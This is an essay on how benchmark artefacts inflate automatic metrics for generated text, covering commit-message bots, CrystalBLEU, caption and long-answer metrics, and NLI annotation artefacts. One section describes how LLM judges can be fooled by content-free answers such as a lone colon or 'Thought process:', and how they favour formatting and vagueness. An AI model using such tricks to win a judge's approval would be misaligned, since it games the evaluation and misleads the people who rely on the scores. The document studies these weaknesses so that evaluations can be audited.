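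By a rough estimate, the bot's messages supplied about three quarters of the matching 4-grams in the original score, although they made up only one in eight references. The estimate assumes that the 384 bot messages in the test references had 12 tokens each, like the two examples above, and that the model reproduced all of them. The 3,000 outputs contained about 15,300 4-grams, of which 29.7%, or about 4,560, matched, and the bot's messages would account for 3,456 of these. Under the same assumptions, they would account for about half of the matching single words.

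Jiang and colleagues published a sign of the problem before anyone looked for bots. They noted that 4-gram precision (p₄) jumped from 7.6 to 42.3 once diffs exceeded 75 tokens, and suggested that the model fitted long diffs better because the training set had more of them. The bot's diffs contain long file paths and identifiers, so most of them probably fell into this group, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

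A flat profile is therefore worth looking for in any older paper that prints the four precisions, since the check doesn't require the data. It indicates that the system reproduced some references whole, but the cause could be templates or automatic text, test items that also occur in the training set, or references copied from the source. To tell these causes apart, an auditor has to read the outputs that match their references exactly.

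### Which of the two changes lowered the score

Liu and colleagues changed the training data and the test data together, so the fall from 31.92 to 14.19 compares two models on two test sets, and we can't tell how much each change contributed. They acknowledged that 16% less data might explain part of the decline. The drop also doesn't mean that the first model wrote worse messages for any given diff than people had thought, because the two scores cover different items.

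Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, supplied the missing comparison. They retrained Jiang and colleagues' model and obtained slightly higher scores than the earlier papers, with the same BLEU script. Then they scored the removed test items and the remaining ones separately:

| Training set | Test items | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All | 34.03 |
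| Original | Only those that the cleaning removes | 97.44 |
| Original | Only those that remain | 11.38 |
| Cleaned | Only those that remain | 15.08 |

Cleaning only the test set lowers the score from 34.03 to 11.38. Cleaning the training set as well raises it to 15.08, so the worry about having less training data was unfounded, at least for this model. The bot messages had inflated the reported score and made the model somewhat worse on the other messages.

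The table also shows how much weight BLEU can give to a template. If 16% of the items score 97.44 and 84% score 11.38, the average over items is 25.1, but BLEU for the whole test set is 34.03. One reason is that BLEU adds up n-gram counts over the whole set, so long references count for more, and the bot's references were longer than most.

Tao and colleagues repeated the test with B-Norm, a variant of BLEU that ignores capitals and adds one to the counts for n above 1, so that a short message without a matching 4-gram does not score zero. Cleaning both sets lowered the B-Norm score by 31%, from 31.11 to 21.60, while ordinary BLEU fell by 56%. B-Norm also agreed better with human ratings of 100 messages on which the BLEU variants disagreed strongly. The artefact was therefore large by both measures, but it made up over half of the score only with ordinary BLEU.

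### The nearest-neighbour system

Since nearly every good output had a close match in the training set, Liu and colleagues built NNGen (Nearest Neighbor Generator), which only looks for such matches. It represents each diff by its word counts and finds the five training diffs with the most similar counts. It then computes BLEU between each of these and the new diff, and returns the commit message of the highest-scoring one unchanged.

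| Dataset | Neural model | NNGen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.92 | 38.55 |
| Cleaned | 14.19 | 16.42 |

NNGen scored higher than the neural model on both the original and the cleaned data. It took about 30 seconds on a CPU, while the neural model took 38 hours to train on a GPU. NNGen's precisions on the original data were 44.6, 37.4, 36.3 and 37.2 for 1-grams to 4-grams, an even clearer example of the flat profile. In a blind comparison on 200 cleaned items, six doctoral students rated NNGen's messages 1.46 out of 4 on average and the neural model's 1.34. The difference was statistically significant but small, and most messages from both systems were poor.

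The bot's references suited this method because even the text in the template slots repeated. Tao and colleagues found that 29.13% of the test messages (about 874) also occurred in the training set before cleaning, and 16.02% (about 404) did after. Cleaning removed 479 items and reduced the number of duplicated messages by about 470, so almost all the removed items must have had an exact duplicate among the training references. Pavel and Rebedea measured a BLEU of 100 for NNGen on .gitrepo files, and over 99 for a small neural network. On Java files, the same two systems scored 13.1 and 2.04.

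Pavel and Rebedea also thought that Liu and colleagues had compared NNGen with a weak neural model. A deeper network of the same general type scored 38.44 on the original data and 16.07 on the cleaned data, just behind NNGen on both. They beat NNGen on both datasets, with 39.54 and 16.86, only after they replaced the names in Java code with placeholders and trained separate networks for different file types. NNGen's earlier advantage therefore depended partly on the choice of neural model. Even the best of these systems lost more than half its score once the bot and trivial messages were removed.

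### A reproduction in 2019 and a review in 2024

In *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs*, van Hal, Post and Wendel (2019), three students at Delft University of Technology, rebuilt the system from its description. Their version used a network half the size and scored 33.63 BLEU on the original dataset, slightly more than the published 31.92. They found the "ignore update" pattern in 12.76% of the test references, and their model had predicted every one correctly. A plot of which input words the model relied on for each output word showed that it was copying the file path from the top of the diff.

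They then went back to the 2 million raw commits and preprocessed them more strictly, replacing version numbers with a placeholder, removing links and identifiers, and cutting each file path in the diffs down to the file name so that the model had no path to copy. BLEU dropped to 3.19. The same procedure gave BLEU scores of 5.33 and 7.31 on commits they had newly collected from popular Java and C# projects.

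These numbers are lower than Liu and colleagues' 14.19, but they are not a better estimate of the bot's effect, because the new procedure made two other changes. It used different rules for which messages to keep, so the test items were largely different, and it removed information that might have helped with ordinary messages. A template most inflates the metrics that reward long matches. BLEU fell 91%, while ROUGE-1, which looks only at single words, fell 46%, from 37.20 to 20.26.

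In April 2024, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues repeated the cleaning on newer data in a critical review, *Automatic Commit Message Generation*. They collected commits from the 1,000 Java projects with the most stars, removed bot messages and meaningless ones, and compared four leading systems before and after this cleaning. They list noise in the datasets as one of three widespread threats to the field's results, because models may learn from it and it can inflate their scores. The other two threats are that systems handle only short diffs and that they write only the subject line of a message. The researchers also tested two language models, UniXcoder and ChatGPT, and thought such models worth trying for long diffs and full messages.

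Some later work starts from already filtered data. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, took its 400 commits from CommitBench, a dataset whose makers had removed bot messages.

### Templates that people write

Many references still follow a few simple patterns after automatic text is removed. Dong and colleagues worked with 90,661 items from the same 2 million commits, limited to changes in Java files, with duplicates excluded. Their four patterns were "Add …", "Remove unused …" or "Remove unnecessary …", "Fix …" and "Don't …", with optional endings. These patterns matched 46.6% of the test references and between 86% and 90% of the messages that five neural systems generated.

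Comparing a pattern's share of the references with its share of the outputs shows which wording a system has learned to use by default. "Fix" messages made up 24% of the references but 47% to 56% of the outputs. All five systems also scored about twice as high on items whose reference matched a pattern as on the rest. The best of them, FIRA, scored 23.57 BLEU on the matching items and 12.17 on the rest.

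Dong and colleagues then replaced every token in the diffs with the mark at the start of its line (plus for added, minus for deleted, blank for unchanged). This input showed how much had changed and where, but contained none of the code. FIRA trained on it still reached 15.42 BLEU, compared with 17.48 when it had the code, and beat two of the other systems that were given the code. Among diffs with only added lines, 39% of the references fit the "Add …" pattern, compared with about 15% of all references, so a system can score fairly well without using the code.

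These references should stay in the benchmark, because they reflect how programmers write and deleting them would remove almost half of it. But a reported score should come with separate figures for items that match a pattern and items that don't. When Dong and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the pattern messages in the training set with other messages, BLEU fell on the pattern items and stayed about the same on the other, harder items.

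### Stock replies in dialogue

Dialogue datasets have a similar problem with replies such as "I don't know", which the neural chatbots of the 2010s were notorious for giving to almost any question. People really say this, so it is neither boilerplate nor an error, but it fits so many questions that a system can learn to produce it regardless of what was asked.

Counting stock replies is simpler than finding templates, because the unit is the whole reply. After lowercasing and removing punctuation, an auditor counts how often each reply occurs and how many different turns it follows. Entropy combines these into one number. If p(s) is the share of a reply's occurrences that follow the turn s, then

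$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

A reply that appears 40 times, each time after a different turn, has an entropy of log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. A reply that also appears 40 times, but always after "how are you", has an entropy of zero. It is a conventional answer to that one question rather than an all-purpose reply.

Removing high-entropy replies from the training set makes them less likely in the output, but the commit message experiment gives reason to doubt that this alone would improve the other replies. Removing them from the test set also discards items for which "I don't know" was the right answer. Scoring the items with high-entropy replies separately keeps them in the benchmark and still shows whether a system's score comes mainly from stock replies.

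## Common n-grams that raise the score of any output

Some n-grams are trivially shared, meaning they are so common in a domain that even unrelated texts contain them. Most are much shorter than a stock reply. Nearly every Java program contains `) ;`, and nearly every English image caption contains "a". Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) found that code comments often begin with "returns the" or "calculates the". Matching these n-grams raises an output's score on any metric that counts matches, whether or not the output is right.

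Common n-grams belong in the references, unlike the bot's commit messages. English captions need articles, and Java needs semicolons to compile. An auditor therefore can't remove these n-grams from the benchmark, but can measure how much of a score they account for.

### Scoring unrelated pairs

The simplest test is to shuffle the references, so that each output is scored against another item's reference, and run the metric with its usual settings. The average over a few shuffles is the baseline score for text in the right language and genre but about the wrong thing. A BLEU score of 25 is 22 points above this baseline if unrelated pairs score 3, but only 7 points above it if they score 18. The shuffle should use the system's real outputs, because long texts share more words than short ones. A stricter version pairs items on the same topic, so that they share topic words as well.

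Researchers who compare metrics for code often reduce this to one number, called distinguishability. For a metric m it is

$$d = \frac{\text{average } m \text{ over pairs of programs that do the same thing}}{\text{average } m \text{ over pairs that do different things}}$$

A value of 1 means that the metric gives the two groups the same average score. The ratio is easy to inflate. If equivalent programs score 0.6 and unrelated ones 0.3, then d is 2, and squaring every score raises it to 4 without changing the ranking of pairs. In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) raised one metric's distinguishability to 120,000 by raising its scores to a high power. They concluded that rankings are the only reliable basis for comparing metrics. An auditor could instead report how often an equivalent pair outscores an unrelated one, which doesn't change when scores are rescaled in this way.

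### CrystalBLEU

Eghbali and Pradel (2022), in *CrystalBLEU*, proposed a version of BLEU for code that leaves out the trivially shared n-grams. GitHub's *CrystalBLEU* page gives the procedure in a few lines of Python. The program counts all the n-grams of one to four tokens in a tokenised corpus, puts the four lengths into a single ranking, and keeps the k most frequent, with k set to 500. It then computes BLEU but ignores every n-gram on that list. With F for the list, the precision for each n becomes

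$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g \notin F} \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\sum_{g \notin F} \text{count of } g \text{ in output}}$$

The rest of the BLEU formula stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has this reference, which adds up a list of prices, and two systems answer as follows:

- Reference: `for ( int i = 0 ; i < n ; i ++ ) total += price [ i ] ;`
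- Output A: `for ( int i = 0 ; i < n ; i ++ ) name [ i ] = null ;`
- Output B: `int i = 0 ; while ( i < n ) { total += price [ i ] ; i ++ ; }`

Output A erases a list of names. Output B adds up the prices correctly, but with a different kind of loop. Assume that the list of frequent n-grams contains everything inside the loop header (`for` to the closing bracket), everything inside `[ i ] ;`, and the single tokens `while`, `{` and `}`. The matches are then:

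| n | A, BLEU | B, BLEU | A, CrystalBLEU | B, CrystalBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18/21 | 20/23 | 0/2 | 3/3 |
| 2 | 15/20 | 14/22 | 0/5 | 3/11 |
| 3 | 13/19 | 10/21 | 0/6 | 3/14 |
| 4 | 11/18 | 6/20 | 0/7 | 3/17 |
| Score | 72.0 | 53.0 | 0 | 31.9 |

BLEU scores the wrong program well above the correct one. Of the wrong program's 78 n-grams, 57 match the reference, and all 57 are on the list of common n-grams. The n-grams left after filtering come mostly from `total += price`, which only the correct program shares with the reference. Neither output is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty doesn't affect either score.

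Eghbali and Pradel tested CrystalBLEU on two existing datasets, BigCloneBench and Concode, and on a new one built from ShareCode, a programming competition site. In the new dataset, solutions count as equivalent if they pass the site's tests for the same problem. Eghbali and Pradel reported that CrystalBLEU distinguished similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as effectively as BLEU and CodeBLEU, an earlier BLEU variant that also compares program structure.

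On the ShareCode data, Zhou and colleagues measured a distinguishability of 2.36 for BLEU and 5.96 for CrystalBLEU in Java, and 2.51 and 6.94 in C++. CrystalBLEU's figures are about 2.5 and 2.8 times as high, but the ratio has the same weakness here. If all the pairs within a group had the same score, squaring BLEU would raise its Java figure to 5.57, nearly as high as CrystalBLEU's, without changing how it ranks the pairs. The gain shows that filtering greatly lowers the scores of unrelated programs, but not that it improves the ranking of pairs by the same factor.

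### Choosing k

If k is too small, trivial matches stay in the score, and if it is too large, the filter starts to remove content. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) reports that the recommended value is 500 and that the best results for Java and C++ came from values between 100 and 1,000. It then uses 500 for scripts that describe driving scenarios, although a specialised language with a small vocabulary may well need a different value.

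In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) followed earlier work in having CrystalBLEU ignore only the 50 most common n-grams for Python. The score still often came out as zero, because this removed almost all the overlap between the two programs being compared. Dristi and Dwyer think the right cut-off for Python needs more study.

An auditor can try several values of k on pairs from outside the test set, measuring the average score of unrelated pairs and the share of good pairs that score zero. Once the average stops falling, a larger k brings no benefit and can give more good pairs a score of zero. The list of frequent n-grams should come from a large corpus in the same language, because the top 500 from a few hundred references will include words specific to particular items. The score also depends on that corpus and on the tokeniser,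 so papers should publish the list along with k.

Instead of deleting a fixed number of n-grams, *Macro-Average* (2021) gives each distinct word equal weight in the average, so a word occurring a thousand times counts no more than one occurring twice. On nine systems' descriptions of database facts, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of meaning. BLEU's correlation was 0.50, which was not statistically significant. BLEU correlated better with fluency ratings, at 0.44 against 0.22, though neither correlation was significant. An advantage for BLEU on fluency would make sense, because much of English grammar is in its most common words.

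### What the filter loses

A program's error can also lie in its common n-grams. Changing the `0` in the reference above to `1` makes the loop skip the first price, yet BLEU gives the faulty program 86.6. If the list of frequent n-grams also includes those in `int i = 1 ; i <`, as it might for Java, CrystalBLEU ignores the only difference between the two programs and gives a score of 100.

Dristi and Dwyer showed the same effect at scale. They took pairs of slow and fast Python programs that solve the same problem, and compared them first with pairs that solve different problems. Then they replaced the unrelated pairs with near-copies in which an automatic tool had made one small change. Each changed program gave the wrong output on all of about 1,000 test inputs. The figures are averages over ten random samples:

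| Metric | Equivalent pairs | Unrelated pairs | d | Faulty near-copies | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 8.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

CrystalBLEU is the best of the four metrics at separating unrelated programs but the worst at separating faulty ones. Dristi and Dwyer call the original test design a serious flaw, because programs for different problems share little except the syntax that CrystalBLEU filters out. Their criticism is fair if the metric is used to test correctness. It matters less to an auditor who only wants to know how much of a score comes from syntax, since the filter is meant to remove syntax.

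Benchmarks mostly compare attempts at the same problem, where filtering out common n-grams seems to help less. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, Zhou and colleagues found that CrystalBLEU's rank correlation with passing the tests was no better than BLEU's in any of four languages. The correlations were almost equal in Python (0.391 for CrystalBLEU and 0.393 for BLEU) and Java, but CrystalBLEU's was clearly lower in JavaScript (0.118 against 0.248) and C++. CrystalBLEU did agree better than BLEU with programmers' ratings of Python snippets (0.411 against 0.374).

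Neither BLEU nor CrystalBLEU can identify a correct program that is written differently from the reference. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found that translated programs with a BLEU above 0.9 frequently failed a check of their results, while programs below 0.7 often passed. Where tests exist, running the code is better than using any of these scores. CrystalBLEU suits the narrower question of whether two programs share anything beyond their language, and *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) includes it among its metrics for that reason.

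### The word "a" in image captions

Common English words can raise scores in the same way as the semicolon. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) used COCO, a dataset of photographs with five human captions each. They treated one caption per photograph as the output of an imaginary system and scored it against the other four. Then they replaced every occurrence of a chosen word, such as "a", with a placeholder for an unknown word and scored the captions again. As a control, they replaced randomly chosen content words until the placeholder made up the same share of the text as it did when they replaced "a".

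| Words replaced | Share of tokens | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.95 | 24.41 | 47.4 | 0.551 |
| "people" | 0.61% | 19.53 | 24.24 | 47.0 | 0.547 |
| "a" | 16.7% | 9.20 | 20.03 | 34.8 | 0.480 |
| Random content words | 16.7% | 13.63 | 19.58 | 41.7 | 0.413 |

Losing "a" lowered BLEU by 53.8%, while losing "people" lowered it by 0.42 points (Caglayan and colleagues round this down to "less than 0.4"). A reader would mind losing "people" far more. But "a" is 27 times as common as "people", and BLEU fell by a similar amount for each 1% of tokens replaced, 0.64 points for "a" and 0.69 for "people". The total drop is larger for "a" because BLEU gives every token about the same weight, articles included, and one token in six is "a".

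The control is stronger evidence against BLEU because it removes the same amount of text in both cases. Removing a sixth of the text as articles lowered BLEU by 10.75 points, while removing a sixth as content words lowered it by only 6.32. This is probably because four other people describing the same photograph will nearly always write "a" but often choose different nouns and verbs, so many of the removed content words weren't adding to the score.

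METEOR, which also matches stems and synonyms and gives more weight to recall, fell by 17.9% without "a" and slightly more without the content words. The newer metric, BERTScore, reduces the problem on this test. It fell by 12.9% without "a" and by almost twice as much without the content words, which is closer to how a person would judge the damage.

Rare words hardly affected any of the scores. Replacing every word that occurred fewer than 30 times in the training captions lowered BLEU by 0.16 points. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered it by 0.33, less than the usual gap between two published systems, even though the change made captions misstate the sex of people in the photographs.

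Caglayan and colleagues then looked for the single training sentence that would score highest if a system gave it as the answer to every item. For MSVD, a set of short video clips, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 BLEU, while the best real system scored 47.9. The sentence's METEOR score was 23.4, close to the 24.3 of an earlier captioning system. On the dialogue dataset DailyDialog, "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8 BLEU, compared with 4.5 for a trained baseline and 6.2 for the best system.

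The search used the test references, so a developer who couldn't see them would probably find a slightly worse sentence. MSVD also has up to 41 references per clip, which gives a generic sentence many chances to match. On COCO, which has five captions per photograph, "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" scored only 9.1 BLEU, against a real system's 34.4. CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives less weight to n-grams found in many captions, was much less vulnerable to generic sentences. "A man is playing" scored 0.15 on it, and the best system scored 0.78.

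### Long answers on ELI5

Common words have a larger effect in longer texts. Any two 200-word English paragraphs contain "the", "of", "is" and "a" many times, and ROUGE-L can count these words as a long common subsequence even when the paragraphs are about different subjects.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, discovered this through their own system. They tested it on ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with about 12 human answers each. The system retrieved seven relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote an answer from them. It reached the top of the public leaderboard, which scored answers by ROUGE-L, and they then tried to find out why.

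They first ran two dummy baselines, which don't attempt the task. One repeated the question five times and the other returned the answer to a random training question. These are the ROUGE-L scores on the validation set, where RAG and BART + DPR are two earlier systems that also looked up documents:

| Answer given | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
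| The question, five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than both earlier systems. The question contains names and nouns that a good answer would probably mention, and repeating it makes the output longer, which by itself raises ROUGE-L. For one question about protecting electronics from solar flares, a random training answer about fast lanes scored 19.4, higher than the 18.6 for the human reference, which explained how to seal a metal container.

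The system also scored 3.2 points higher than the human answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed people both answers without saying which was which, 68% preferred the human one and 14% the system's. The human score is probably a little low, because people who post on Reddit can read the earlier answers and may deliberately add something different, but that can't explain why people preferred the human answers by nearly five to one. Caglayan and colleagues had already found the same pattern on COCO, where human captions scored 19.5 BLEU against each other and a captioning system scored 30.3.

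Next, they replaced the seven Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones, and ROUGE-L went from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges could hardly tell the difference either. They preferred the answers written from relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and those written from random ones 33%, with the rest ties. At a second setting of the system, they slightly preferred the answers written from random paragraphs. ROUGE-L barely changed in this case because the system was not using the paragraphs, not because the metric had missed a difference.

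The model may not have needed the retrieved passages, because it had probably seen similar questions in training. For 300 validation questions, Krishna and colleagues retrieved the most similar training questions and had three workers judge each pair. 81% of the questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, although ELI5 had been filtered for such duplicates by comparing words. The workers' agreement was only fair. An automatic classifier found paraphrases for just 43.6% of the whole validation set, but it missed many pairs that differed in wording.

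Questions the system had already seen in paraphrase did not consistently score higher than the others, though one would expect them to. By the workers' labels, they scored 24.3 and the others 24.8. By the classifier's labels, they scored 24.6 and the others 24.2. Either the system gained little from having seen the questions, or ROUGE-L is too insensitive to show the gain. Random answers score 16.2 and human ones 21.2, which leaves little room for a gain to appear.

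The systems in this comparison are long out of date, but the two dummy baselines contain no model, so their scores are as informative about ELI5 and ROUGE-L now as they were in 2021. The baselines take minutes to run, and any paper that reports ROUGE on long answers could include them.

### Learned metrics and judge models

Learned metrics also score unrelated text too highly, although BERTScore's better result on the captions supports the usual suggestion to replace n-gram counts with a metric that compares meaning. The pizza sentence scored 0.373 on BERTScore across the whole COCO test set, compared with 0.628 for a real system, even after a standard rescaling meant to bring unrelated text down to about zero. This general correction is too small for captions because they resemble one another more than arbitrary sentences do.

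CodeBERTScore, which applies the same idea to code, gives random pairs of unrelated Java programs an average of 0.78 before rescaling. No score can exceed 1, so its distinguishability is at most 1/0.78, or 1.28. Zhou and colleagues report 9.56 for Java, presumably from rescaled scores, while Dristi and Dwyer found 1.25 for Python.

A high starting point is a problem because the scores above it don't reflect meaning alone. Dristi and Dwyer tested metrics on 1,000 pairs of Python programs that do the same thing, where an ideal metric's scores would not depend on how alike the two programs look. CodeBERTScore's rank correlation with surface similarity was 0.88, about the same as CodeBLEU's and higher than CrystalBLEU's 0.59. CodeScore, a language model trained on the results of running code, had the lowest correlation at 0.35, but it still scored the faulty near-copies far above the correct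 rewrites.

Some judge models accept answers with no content at all, though they rarely mistake an answer about traffic for one about solar flares. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave judge models a question, the correct answer and a response consisting only of a stock opener such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", or even a single colon. Many judges, including well-known commercial models, marked these responses as correct, though the rates varied enormously between judges and between datasets. Larger models were often worse. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt sharply reduced the errors on maths problems, and so did training a judge on 20,000 empty openers labelled as wrong.

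Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, repeated the test with seven open judge models, 14 kinds of empty answer and 471 maths problems. One judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of the problems, while the model it was built from did so on 13%, even though the judge graded ordinary answers more accurately. A small judge called xVerify accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. These results suggest that the weakness is specific to certain judges rather than inherent in using a model as a judge, and that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to which judges have it.

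Surface style is a more widespread problem. It is the closest equivalent to a trivially shared n-gram because a system can add it to any answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and other markdown formatting. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the judges' higher rates are hard to attribute to readability.

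Vague wording can have a similar effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models used as evaluators differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness, rewarding both too much. With such a judge, stock replies can still score well if they are vague, and no list of n-grams will catch them.

An auditor can test a judge the same way as a metric, by giving it a stock phrase, another item's answer and a reformatted copy of each real answer. The test with reformatted copies needs to control for length, because formatting tends to add tokens. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length by discarding any pair in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one, except when length is the bias being tested.

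## Wording that shows who wrote the references and how

Many habits of wording are too rare to stand out in a frequency list for the whole benchmark. If twenty people write equal numbers of summaries and one of them opens half of theirs with "In a surprise move", the phrase appears in only 2.5% of the references. An auditor can spot it by grouping the references by writer and comparing the groups. The statistics for this comparison come from classification research, where the groups were the labels a system had to predict.

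### Words that gave away the label

In SNLI, the best-known case, a classifier could often predict the label of a sentence pair without seeing the first sentence, which was a photo caption. Crowd workers read the caption and wrote three sentences about the photo: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in these new sentences. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

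The workers had evidently found quick ways to produce each kind of sentence. For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral one, they added something the caption didn't mention, often a reason or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". "Nobody" was a strong sign of contradiction, and so was "sleeping", because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" was another, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example that turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors".

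Gururangan and colleagues found such words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a word w and a label c,

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

PMI is zero when a label is as common among examples containing the word as it is overall. With three equally common labels and natural logarithms, it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10. Every word that occurs only once reaches this maximum, because its one occurrence has only one label. The researchers therefore added 100 to the raw counts. A word seen once then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI is almost zero. Even the highest-ranked words were fairly rare. None of the top five for contradiction occurred in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier must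 have relied on many small habits of wording.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier saw only the second sentence, yet it did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, where crowd workers had written the second sentences. The classifier also scored 86.6% on a dataset whose sentences came from templates, so such clues can appear in text that crowd workers did not write. On that dataset, guessing the most common label would give 65.4%, and the best published system had scored 80.6%.

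Systems that saw both sentences seem to have relied on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues retested three of these systems, and the best was right on 93.4% of the items their word-counting classifier had solved, but on only 72.7% of the rest.

### A test that accounts for frequency

Adding 100 to every count works, but nothing in particular recommends 100 over 50. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a standard significance test instead. If a token occurs n times, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label and p₀ is the expected share, then

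$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a token occurs 400 times in a dataset with three equally common labels, and 180 of those occurrences (45%) have the label "contradiction". Chance would give about 133. The statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.45 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 400}} = \frac{0.1167}{0.0236} = 4.95$$

For a single token chosen in advance, a score above 2.58 would be significant at the 1% level. But an auditor who tests 10,000 tokens at that level should expect about a hundred false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives one in a million, or a threshold of about 4.89 if deviations in either direction count. The token just passes, but it would fail if the auditor tested every token against all three labels, because 30,000 tests would raise the threshold to 5.10. When a token is this close to the threshold,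 the auditor should read the sentences it occurs in, whether or not it passes.

PMI and z can rank tokens in opposite orders:

| Token | Occurrences | Share with one label | PMI (unsmoothed) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 | 100% | 1.10 | 3.16 |
| Fairly common | 400 | 45% | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Very common | 10,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 5.66 |

Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 different words in SNLI and found far more deviations than one would expect from a PMI ranking. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the "neutral" label, presumably because workers added so many purposes, such as "to catch a stick".

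They also checked whether trained models had learned these weaker associations. They gave a model trained on SNLI one-word inputs and, for each label, compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

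### Whether a single word should ever predict the label

Calling every word above the threshold an artefact requires assuming, as Gardner and colleagues do, that no single word should carry any information about the label in a test of language understanding. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or follow a "not", and judges the whole sentence. A dataset that tests for this competence would have to contain "amazing" equally often in positive and negative reviews.

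In real reviews, the word does help predict the reviewer's opinion, and Gardner and colleagues agree that a system for sorting them should use it. They argue that such a system would be useful but wouldn't show that a machine understands how people express opinions. Whether a correlation is an artefact or a fact about the world can therefore depend on what the benchmark is for. "Animal" raises a similar difficulty in SNLI, since knowing that a dog is an animal is part of the task.

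Grammar causes exceptions too. In one task, a system had to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, and the answer was almost always the same when "have" was followed by "of". Gardner and colleagues did not count this as an artefact, because English hardly allows the alternative. They also admit that applying the rule to single words but not to more complex features is somewhat arbitrary.

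Sample size is a bigger practical problem. For a fixed difference, z grows with the square root of n, so in a large enough dataset even a trivial preference becomes significant. The very common token in the table occurs with one label 36% of the time instead of 33%, which would hardly help anyone guess the label. An auditor can use the z-score to judge how confident to be that a difference exists, but still has to check p̂ to see whether it is large. Like the log-likelihood ratio, the formula assumes that occurrences are independent, although one worker may have written hundreds of the sentences.

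Given these limits, the test is a good way to choose which words to examine, but I would not use the number of words above the line to measure how bad a dataset is.

### From labels to writers

A generation benchmark has no labels, but the same formula works for any way of dividing the references into groups if p₀ is set to the group's share of all the references. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) set p₀ this way in *CKBP v2*, using each label's actual share of a set of common-sense statements, only about a fifth of which were plausible. They ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times.

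Suppose one writer produced 12% of a benchmark's summaries. The phrase "in a bid to" occurs in 150 summaries, and 45 of those (30%) are by this writer, where 18 would be expected:

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.12}{\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88 / 150}} = 6.78$$

The counts here are document frequencies. Several groupings are worth trying if the benchmark's makers kept the records:

| Group the references by | A high z may point to | Rule out first |
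|---|---|---|
| Writer | A personal stock phrase | One writer having most of the items on a topic |
| Collection batch | New instructions or software | News events of the period |
| Original language | Translated wording | Names and places from one country |
| Human or machine origin | A model's habits | Differences in file format or length |

If the dataset's makers assigned items to writers at random, the test no longer depends on the assumption about competency. Differences between the sources then can't explain why one writer uses a phrase two and a half times as often as expected, so the cause must be the writer. Without random assignment, an auditor can compare writers within one topic, or shuffle whole documents between groups as Mildenberger did.

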